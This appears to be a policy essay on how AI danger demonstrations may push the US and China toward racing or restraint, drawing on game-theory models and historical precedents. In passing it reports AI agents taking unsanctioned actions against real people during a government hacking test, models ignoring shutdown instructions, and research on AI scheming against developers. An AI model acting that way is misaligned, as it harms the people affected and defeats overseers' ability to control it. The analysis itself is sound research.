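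In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by restating the central claim that no superpower would stay passive while its rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that a superpower in that position would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that governments can make the situation more stable. The original paper suggests that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks states would never make such threats, but it does not supply the missing red line.

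IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal, a doubt that also applies to Aschenbrenner's argument. A state can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. If arsenals are that hard to disable, the leading state would gain less by winning the race, and the state behind it would have less reason to strike first.

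The deterrence proposal also includes some racing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more chips at home while they deter each other from seeking superintelligence. A government persuaded by them might speed up its military use of AI while giving up the more dangerous goal of superintelligence.

### Whose system is dangerous

The worked example assumes that a race between two states is no more dangerous than one state racing alone. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 30% to more than 50%, holding would be better even against a rival that was racing. The example also assumes that the disaster is only as bad as the original prize is good. If officials thought the disaster was ten times worse than that, racing alone would stop being attractive at a risk of about 5% instead of 25%. Finally, the example leaves out that governments have intermediate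 options between holding and racing, can change course as they watch each other, and listen to companies that would profit from a race without bearing most of its risks.

Most importantly, the example leaves out the possibility that the two states disagree about the danger. A government may think that only its rival's system would cause a disaster, because its own engineers are better or its own institutions more careful. Suppose it sees a 30% risk of disaster from the rival's racing and none from its own. If the rival holds, it expects 100 from racing and 50 from holding. If the rival races, it expects −2 from racing and −30 from holding. It therefore races whatever the rival does. The rival may understand that its own system is dangerous and prefer to avoid a race, but it will race too once it expects the overconfident government to.

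Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states are rational and well informed, but real officials can easily fall into it. Michael Kuiken's preference for an American AGI comes close, and officials who speak of winning the race presumably expect their own side to survive it. A demonstration with a Chinese model does nothing to correct this belief and may strengthen it. An official would change her mind only if the failure involved her own country's best systems, run by people she considers competent. The unsanctioned actions during AISI's routine hacking test come closer to this than most laboratory experiments, because a government's own AI safety specialists ran the test.

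## What a rival learns from a demonstration and whether it believes it

A test can convince one government that its own best systems are dangerous, but whether that government holds back also depends on its rival. The rival's officials can often read about the same test, and they may conclude that the other side is strong, that the technology is dangerous, or both. Game theorists have modelled how such knowledge changes a race, and their results are relevant to who should run a demonstration and who should see it.

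### Why knowing the rival's strength can add danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability x and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

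Suppose a leader with a capability of 0.9 faces a rival at 0.3. The rival's highest possible score is 0.3, which it gets by dropping every precaution. The leader can keep a safety level just under 0.6 and still win, so the chance of disaster is a little over 40%. If the rival is at 0.8 instead, the leader can keep a safety level of only about 0.1, and the chance of disaster is about 90%. The leader's technology is the same in both cases, but it takes more risk against the stronger rival because it knows the race is close.

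The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0 for teams that do not care who wins to 1 for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, capped at 1, which is complete safety. At e = 1, this gives the same 0.6 against the weak rival and 0.1 against the strong one. At e = 0.5, the leader can be completely safe against the weak rival and keeps 0.2 against the strong one, because a rival that minds losing less will give up less safety to win.

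Suppose two bitter enemies (e = 1) each know only their own capability. Each chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a leader with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45 whatever its rival's capability is. If it learned that its rival was at 0.3, it could be more careful. If it learned that its rival was at 0.8, it would cut most of its precautions.

The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. All capabilities within the range are equally likely. A wider range means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

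| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which Armstrong and colleagues call an example of an information hazard. But if the teams already know their own capabilities, telling them about each other's increases the danger only in the middle row. It makes no difference in the top row and reduces the danger in the bottom one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, so their summary, that danger rises the more teams know, is broader than their results.

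In this model, a government that secretly tests its own AI systems moves from the first column of the table to the second, which makes a disaster more likely. That is a poor argument against testing, because the model lets a team pick any safety level without knowing anything about its system, whereas real engineers need tests to find out which precautions work. The model is more useful as a warning about published comparisons. When AISI reports that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, it tells the US and Chinese governments that this part of the race is close.

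### When a small lead does not settle the race

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one that allows for luck. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where a larger m makes a lead more decisive. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

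They found that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. States that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. This danger outweighs the benefit only when a small lead is likely to settle the outcome. The paper measures how decisive a small lead is with a parameter, m. In its main numerical example, where enmity is high, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

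When a race is less decisive, cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by less. Two states that know they are equally strong therefore restore their precautions quickly. States that know only their own strength do so more slowly, and weak ones keep taking risks even though their rival may be too far ahead to catch.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the cost of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four. The paper suggests that an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of their build-up came after they learned how few the Soviets had.

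Timing may matter as well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. They became more secretive and hurried as it grew clear that a bomb would work. If races become more decisive towards the end, as the paper infers, publishing capabilities early is safer than publishing them late.

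It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. AISI found that success on its simulated networks rose steadily with computation, which suggests that a state can improve its hacking ability fairly predictably by using more computation. Nobody has comparable evidence about who would reach superintelligence first. By showing officials that a method works, a striking demonstration could make them believe the race is more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger. They gave excitement about language models as an example, though that excitement looks better founded after the hacking results of 2026.

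Both models begin by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger, both states took fewer precautions, because each benefited less from its own care. This version probably fits AI better. AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine test, and a state could suffer such an accident whether or not it was ahead.

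### When both sides know the danger

In both models, each side already knows how likely a disaster is at every level of safety and is uncertain only about who is stronger. The models therefore don't cover a demonstration that persuades both sides that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to this case when they vary how bad a disaster would be. On average, a race is at least as safe when its participants care more about avoiding disaster, but a state that cares a great deal will still cut corners on safety against a rival that cares less.

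*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by 4%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 6% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, each firm's profits grow by 3%. Racing benefits the firms jointly only if it brings a risk of disaster below about 3% a year. But each firm is also tempted to pull ahead alone, so they may race even when both would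 prefer not to.

The paper finds that when the risk is low, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium but racing is, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This supports the advocates of demonstrations, because evidence of greater danger could make an unavoidable race avoidable, provided both sides accept the evidence.

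Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a catastrophe that strikes everyone cannot deter anyone in a winner-takes-all race, because each side would suffer it equally whether it went first or second. Suppose someone is certain to deploy a system with a 30% chance of disaster, and the winner gets 100 if it works while the loser gets nothing. On average, winning is then worth 70 more than losing, however terrible the disaster. Tan concludes that even real accidents will not slow the race if humanity survives them.

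His argument is sound if someone is certain to deploy the system. If one side's delay might lead the other to delay, the size of the disaster matters again, as in the earlier payoff example. Tan accepts that rivals may cooperate before a race begins, and says his model describes a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate. Some company leaders do not entirely assume this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join.

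In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this answer and ask why such agreements are hard to reach. In this second model, a firm that stops development cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if it knew the other would. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or never stop.

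Better information about each other can make rival firms less likely to stop. If each firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At intermediate levels of trust, a small increase in transparency can therefore break an agreement, though a large increase would restore it. A demonstration may convince both sides of the danger and still leave each unsure whether the other will stop.

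Openness about capability also has a different effect once rivals can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it mainly uses what it knows about its rival to judge how many precautions it can take without falling behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm keeps watching the other and can speed up if the other stops cooperating. If firms can hide new models for a time before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy about capability may therefore be safer for rivals with no prospect of agreement but more dangerous for those trying to keep one.

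### Why a rival may doubt the warning

All of this assumes that each side believes the evidence of danger it is shown. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, drops that assumption. It describes two competing AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting an approaching risk. Each laboratory decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning has to consider whether its rival exaggerated the risk to slow it down.

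The paper describes a "hysteresis trap" in which each laboratory fears falling behind, so it sets its risk threshold for acting higher than any warning can reach. Even compelling evidence then does not produce a joint response. Governments could fall into the same trap if they promise to act on a serious enough warning but keep raising the standard for what counts as one.

The paper also finds that a laboratory can damage trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. For example, suppose a rival thinks a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test gives an alarming result 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. If the rival knows that the laboratory ran the test once and would have published any result, an alarming result should raise its estimate to 53%. But if the laboratory might have run ten independent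 versions of the test and shown only the worst result, the estimate should rise only to about 22%, because ten tests of a safe system would produce at least one alarming result about 89% of the time.

Many control-failure demonstrations have this weakness because researchers search for cases in which a model misbehaves. One such case may convince a sympathetic American official, but a Chinese official who already distrusts American safety warnings will ask how many set-ups the researchers tried first.

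A capability demonstration is harder to doubt for long. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the rival's engineers can examine the flaw themselves. A suspicious rival may therefore accept that the other side's AI is powerful but dismiss the claim that nobody can control it, even if the researchers gave equal weight to both.

According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence on its own. For AI, this probably means having models of similar strength and researchers who know how to test them. China has both, so its researchers can repeat a shutdown experiment on Chinese models without relying on an American company. American researchers have already reported misbehaviour in DeepSeek R1 and other Chinese systems.

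A rival needs a comparable system to test a warning, but a rival that has one is also close enough to make the race dangerous. A distant laggard might compete less once it knew how far behind it was, but it couldn't test the warning. The United States and China seem to be close, at least in hacking. Each could check much of what the other says about control, but also has reason to fear that it would lose the lead by being cautious.

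### Public, private and joint demonstrations

An organisation planning a demonstration can respond to this problem by separating evidence of danger from evidence of relative strength. A rival learns little about how to overtake a model from the rate at which the model ignores a shutdown instruction, but if its hacking scores are published beside those of Chinese models, both sides learn how close they are. Researchers cannot always separate the two kinds of evidence, because some failures of control are alarming only when the model is highly capable, but they can often choose what to emphasise.

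Publication lets outsiders criticise the method and lets the rival repeat the test. These are good reasons to publish experiments on control, especially those on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The case for publishing capability comparisons is weaker if the race is close and decisive. If it is close but not decisive, Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy could be worse than publication.

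A private briefing does not reveal the gap to the rival, but it also gives the rival no evidence of the danger. If the briefing makes the home government more cautious, its officials still have to worry about a rival that has not seen the same evidence. If the rival hears of the meeting, it may suspect a secret weapon. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that keep their knowledge secret may find it harder to build the trust they need for an agreement.

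The home government could instead show its evidence to the rival's officials in private. They would still wonder what it had left out. Their doubts would ease if they could choose some of the tests or had enough detail to repeat the work themselves, but either could reveal how the home government's models work.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They think that methods for verifying what another country is doing with AI, and shared protocols, may be especially suitable for cooperation. Tests for skills related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are much less suitable, because they can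 involve information that governments keep secret.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. A test of whether a model accepts shutdown might be shared in the same way, since a government can describe the test fully without describing the model.

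Rivals can also run the same test separately. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which countries work together, from coordination, in which they pursue an agreed goal separately. American and Chinese institutes could agree on a control test, including how many times to run it and what counts as failure, and promise to report every result. Each would then run it on its own country's models. Fixing the method in advance would remove most of the suspicion about selective disclosure, and each government would see any failure in systems built by its own engineers. The early-warning paper offers a procedure for scoring warnings that might serve as a starting point. It draws on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that schemes against its developers.

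The researchers for such a project already know each other to some extent. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors. By contrast, the British and American institutes that jointly assessed Kimi K3 in 2026 belong to allied countries. To Beijing, the assessment was a judgment of a Chinese model published by two foreign governments, with an estimate of how far the model trailed.

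In parallel tests, each side could lie about its results or secretly use a model trained to pass. Inspectors would need a way to confirm which model a country had tested, which is one reason to begin with research on verification. Katzke and Futerman suggest that such checks might mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep the agreement. Both governments would probably start with models they had already released, since neither would want the other near its best unreleased system. But tests of released models would reveal little about each side's hidden capabilities, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

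## How states reacted to earlier technologies once they were shown them

Governments' reactions to earlier dangerous technologies are a rough check on the game theory. Five cases are useful for AI: the atomic bomb, nuclear testing, biological weapons, cyberattacks, and China's response to a program that played the board game Go. In some cases, documents and dates closely tie the demonstration to what a government did next, while in others the link rests mostly on a plausible story.

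### The atomic bomb

The American bomb project began partly with a warning. The physicist Leo Szilard had tried to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret from Germany. In 1939 he helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, telling President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. A 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible probably did more than the letter to turn a small research effort into a huge one. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, think it plausible that the scientists who raised the alarm did harm by hastening the nuclear arms race.

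The scientists also had a warning about their own work in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon made this look extremely unlikely, and the project went on. Arthur Compton's limit on the acceptable risk, three chances in a million, comes from an interview published in 1959, so it is weak evidence of what anyone decided at the time. The scientists could answer the question with physics they already understood, but nobody can similarly calculate whether a future AI system will obey. The scientists also kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although they had originally hurried because they feared a German bomb.

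The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the world what an atomic bomb could do. Joseph Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies and had a small programme of his own. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree that put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. The Soviet Union tested one four years later. The surviving decree makes this the best-documented case of a display of power speeding up a rival's work. But the end of the war had also freed people and money, and the Soviet Union would very probably have built a bomb eventually anyway.

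The United States then tried to negotiate while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while foreign observers, including Soviet ones, watched. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

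The Soviet response to the American atomic bomb is some evidence against Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning in AI. Few countries have ever had a clearer lead than the United States had in nuclear weapons in 1946, and the Soviet Union chose to catch up rather than accept a deal. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin had a realistic hope of catching up, and that a larger lead would remove that hope. Stalin might also have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, whoever was ahead.

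### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Its force equalled about 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

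The US hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in March 1954, was both a capability demonstration and a failure of control, and people reacted to both. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within five weeks, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, which had already been working on hydrogen bombs for years, continued its program and tested a more advanced design in November 1955.

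Countries took more than nine years to agree on a treaty. In that time scientists found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and in children's teeth, so fallout began to worry American parents as well as Pacific islanders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed within weeks. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

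In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. On the day it ended, President Kennedy wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that their countries should give priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

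Kennedy's letter is good evidence that the Cuban missile crisis helped the two leaders reach an agreement. The crisis showed them both that they could use the bomb without meaning to, though it taught them nothing new about the bomb's power. Fallout probably explains why they agreed on a test ban rather than something else. Nobody can say whether the crisis or the fallout would have been enough alone.

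The treaty also required the two powers to give up little. Both already had hydrogen bombs, could detect most forbidden tests from a distance, and could keep testing underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before. France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused to sign. So governments stopped most of the harm because of the evidence, but they continued the arms race that had caused it.

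### Biological weapons

The plainest statement that a warning backfired is in a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He told a colleague that they had become aware of biological weapons only when the enemy drew their attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". Bakerlee and Alexanian quote the message, which an American reporter found on a computer he bought in Kabul. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) also say in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme.

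Al-Zawahiri's message deserves some weight because he was writing privately and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. But it is one man's account, and it comes from a small group with few scientists, the kind for which Nick Bostrom's attention hazard is greatest. Lewis and colleagues think easily discovered information can be safe to share when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it already, but risky when there are many unsophisticated ones. The message is therefore poor evidence of how the US or Chinese government would react to a test of an AI system.

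Bakerlee and Alexanian also explain why a warning can matter even if it only brings forward something people would have learned anyway. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and that everyone will know about in ten years. If someone publicises it now, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. A government that learns of AI's power a few years early likewise has more time to race, but also more time to negotiate.

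Even a ban can draw attention to a weapon. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan inferred from the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful. It then developed and used them in the Second World War. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor usually credited with this argument, went on to run the programme, so he had his own reasons for making it.

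Something similar may have happened in the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had read about Western advances in genetics and used them to win military support for new research. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of official hostility to genetics, and the armed forces had money. The government secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

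An ambitious Soviet scientist described ordinary published Western research to generals as a military opportunity. The Western scientists had not demonstrated a weapon or warned about one. Alibek's account of the decisions that followed is secondhand, because he joined the Soviet biological weapons programme later, and many of the Soviet records remain closed. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe it had, so suspicion of the United States may explain the Soviet decisions as much as the new science does.

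### An attack on the Pentagon's own networks

The nearest precedent for the hacking tests that officials see today is an American exercise called Eligible Receiver. In June 1997, 25 officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into the Defense Department's networks using only commercially available tools, according to *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016). The team needed only four of the 14 days the organisers had allowed. On the first day it entered the centre that would transmit the president's orders in wartime, and most of the officers running the computers there did not notice. Only one person in the department, a technician in a Marine unit, responded effectively.

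Officials had already received the same warning in writing. In November 1996 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for "extraordinary action" against the threat and said it had made similar recommendations for three years in a row. A few weeks before the exercise, the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, briefed John Hamre, who was about to become deputy defence secretary. Hamre told him he was getting a headache. But Kaplan writes that Hamre felt a sense of urgency once he saw the results of the exercise. He asked a room full of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and learned that nobody was.

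Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that officials respond to what they see and ignore what they read. Hamre had distrusted the NSA for years and tried to cut its budget, but the team convinced him with evidence from his own department, including recordings of officers giving away their passwords.

The department then moved fairly quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the creation of a joint task force for network defence on 23 July 1998, 13 months after the exercise, according to the official history of JTF-GNO, a later unit that defended the military's networks. The defence secretary approved the task force's charter that December. By 1999 the government had set aside more than $500 million to improve computer security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*.

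A real intrusion was also a cause. In February 1998 intruders broke into Defense Department systems in an episode named Solar Sunrise. Hamre called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen, according to the National Security Archive (2023), though the culprits turned out to be teenagers. The task force's first commander, John Campbell, said that the unit grew out of Eligible Receiver and that Solar Sunrise reinforced the lesson, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) also treats both events as wake-up calls.

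It is less clear whether the exercise also encouraged the United States to attack other countries' networks. Hack Curio's *They Now Know That the Horse Is Out of the Barn* argues that since Eligible Receiver, secretive agencies have dominated American cybersecurity and built arsenals of hacking tools in response to real and simulated attacks. But on 3 March 1997, three months before the exercise, the defence secretary had already authorised the National Security Agency to develop computer attack techniques, according to the agency's *Cryptolog Vol. XXIII, No. 1* (1997). The new task force had no attack mission until April 2001, when its commanders added one and planned to expand its staff from about 25 to 145, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

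So the exercise helped create an organisation that offensive hackers later joined, though it did not start American offensive hacking. Defence and attack separated again in 2004 and came together in 2010 as Cyber Command. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* traces the command back through these units. Minihan had wanted both defence and attack from the beginning. In his briefing to Hamre, he described the opportunities of information warfare as well as its threats, and asked for a larger budget to exploit those opportunities.

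Historians know the dates well but not everything officials saw. Martelle (2018) used newly declassified documents in *Eligible Receiver 97* to describe a third part of the exercise, with mock hostage-taking and terrorist attacks, that earlier accounts had missed. Campbell and the leader of the NSA team are among those pressing for the release of more records. They know the subject very well, but they also have an interest in seeing the exercise as important.

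### AlphaGo and China's plan

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. It was harmless and worked as intended, so it could affect governments only by showing how capable AI had become.

In July 2017 China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *China*, an extract from his popular book, that this was less than two months after Ke Jie resigned the last game of his match. The match cannot have prompted the plan, because the central authorities had approved the drafting by July 2016, ten months before Ke Jie played, according to the analyst Elsa Kania's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018).

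The victory over Lee Sedol is a better candidate. It came at least a decade earlier than experts had expected, and Kania writes that it appears to have helped prompt the decision. But Chinese interest in AI predated the match. In 2015 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had proposed a large state programme called China Brain and said he would welcome military funding for it. The engineer Pan Yunhe had already led research on a national AI strategy. In August 2016, five months after the match, the government launched 15 science megaprojects, none of which was for AI. The science ministry did not announce a sixteenth, for AI, until May 2017.

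Kania has also offered a different explanation in Business Standard's *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, where she says that American plans and policies released in 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. The article dates the American reports to the end of that year, when the Chinese had already started drafting. If so, the reports could have influenced the plan's contents, and perhaps its priority, but not the decision to write one.

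*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), written by the plan's translators, explains the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. It points to China's tradition of central planning, the health costs of an ageing population, and a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted a programme to run. The plan itself, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), refers to seizing a strategic opportunity and building a first-mover advantage. It also calls for laws, ethical norms and supervision to keep AI safe and controllable, so a government can plan to win and plan for safety in the same document. AlphaGo may well have mattered, and a government would hardly admit that a board game had frightened it, but the evidence of its influence consists mostly of dates and the judgement of outside analysts.

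American officials could watch the same matches but responded much less. Six months after China published its plan, experts in the United States were complaining that the White House had done little, according to Business Standard. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from the publication of the Chinese plan. China, which was behind, had been impressed by a Western program, and its response then alarmed the United States. DeepSeek's R1 later shocked Washington too.

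### What the cases have in common

The table gives the main policy response in each case and how strong the evidence is that the demonstration caused it. Biological weapons have two rows because the two programmes had little in common.

| What people saw | Main response | Time taken | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | Soviet crash programme | Two weeks | Strong, but only for speeding up existing work |
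| Castle Bravo and the Cuban missile crisis | Partial test ban | Nine years after Bravo, ten months after Cuba | Good for the two together |
| American fears of bioterrorism | Al-Qaeda's weapons programme | Unclear | One private message |
| Western genetics research | Larger Soviet weapons programme | Unclear | Mainly a defector's account |
| Eligible Receiver | Joint task force for defence | 18 months | Good, but real intrusions also contributed |
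| AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol | China's national AI plan | 16 months | Mostly dates and analysts' judgement |

States started racing sooner than they agreed on restraint. Stalin could order a crash programme by himself, whereas a test ban needed his successor and an American president to want one at the same time. Racing would start sooner even if a demonstration made officials equally keen on both. Someone who judges the effect of an AI demonstration after a few months is therefore likely to see the racing and miss any restraint that comes later.

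The nuclear cases support the idea that rivals accept limits only when both have the technology. The Soviet Union refused international control when it had no bomb and accepted a test ban when it had hydrogen bombs. But having the technology on both sides is not enough, since several states have had military hackers for decades without agreeing to anything like the test ban. It is not always necessary either. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he could do this because he had nuclear weapons.

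People seem to have reacted differently to harm or weakness at home than to a rival's strength. Stalin and, less certainly, China's leaders saw what another country could do and tried to match it. American parents who read about strontium in milk, and generals who learned that their own networks were open to attack, wanted protection. This is a modest reason to expect more caution after demonstrations in which a country's own AI systems fail or its own people suffer. But countries could seek protection and still compete. Nuclear tests continued underground, and the task force that began by defending networks took up attacking them within three years.

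In several cases, someone in or close to the government already wanted a programme and used the news to argue for it. Ishii, Ovchinnikov and Minihan all did this, and Robin Li had his proposal ready before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. If demonstrations usually work this way, their effect depends heavily on which officials and businessmen already have a plan, and the same AI test could lead to a treaty in one year and a crash programme in another.

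### The demonstrations nobody remembers

These cases are famous because something happened afterwards, so they are a poor guide to what demonstrations usually do. Suppose that of 100 demonstrations, 90 change nothing, six speed up a race and four lead to restraint. A historian who knows only the ten that had an effect would conclude that demonstrations speed up a race 60% of the time, when the true figure is 6%.

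Accounts of Eligible Receiver include some earlier demonstrations that would otherwise be missing from the record. Before Minihan proposed the exercise, he had heard about smaller ones in which hackers attacked individual Army and Air Force units, and he had been told that the hackers always won. Those exercises evidently did not lead the Defense Department to put anyone in charge of defending all its networks. Kaplan mentions them only because Eligible Receiver later did.

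The effect of even a successful demonstration can wear off. In E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, the researcher Herb Lin says Eligible Receiver got attention from many people who would otherwise have given none, but his remark appears in a section headed "Back to sleep". In 2008, 11 years after Eligible Receiver, hostile software spread through the military's networks, and JTF-GNO's history calls that a wake-up call too.

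The surviving records probably make racing look more common than it was. A crash programme leaves decrees, budgets and weapons, while an official who quietly decides not to build something may leave a memo or nothing. Luck also affects which cases are known. Al-Qaeda's programme might not be among them if the reporter in Kabul had bought a different computer. Secrecy could hide failures on either side, including warnings that started weapons programmes nobody has yet discovered.

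The cases are also not independent of each other. Commentators called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and the commission that wanted an AGI programme named it after the Manhattan Project. People who know these stories may react to a new technology as they believe governments reacted to the old ones, so a pattern can recur partly because people already know about it.

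Most importantly, none of these technologies could act against the people who built it. Castle Bravo comes closest, but that test went wrong because its designers made a mistake about physics, which they could measure and correct before the next test. We can therefore learn much more from this history about how states respond to a display of power than about how they would respond to a machine that disobeys.

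## What officials took from demonstrations in hearings, surveys and war games

In 2025 members of Congress questioned an AI company about models that had disobeyed the people running them. These hearings are the closest thing to direct evidence of which lesson officials draw from a control failure. But the hearings are a small sample, and the speakers were legislators performing in public, while many of the most important officials work in secret. A study of what would change sceptics' minds and a long series of war games provide some further evidence, though neither was designed to study officials.

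### A hearing about winning

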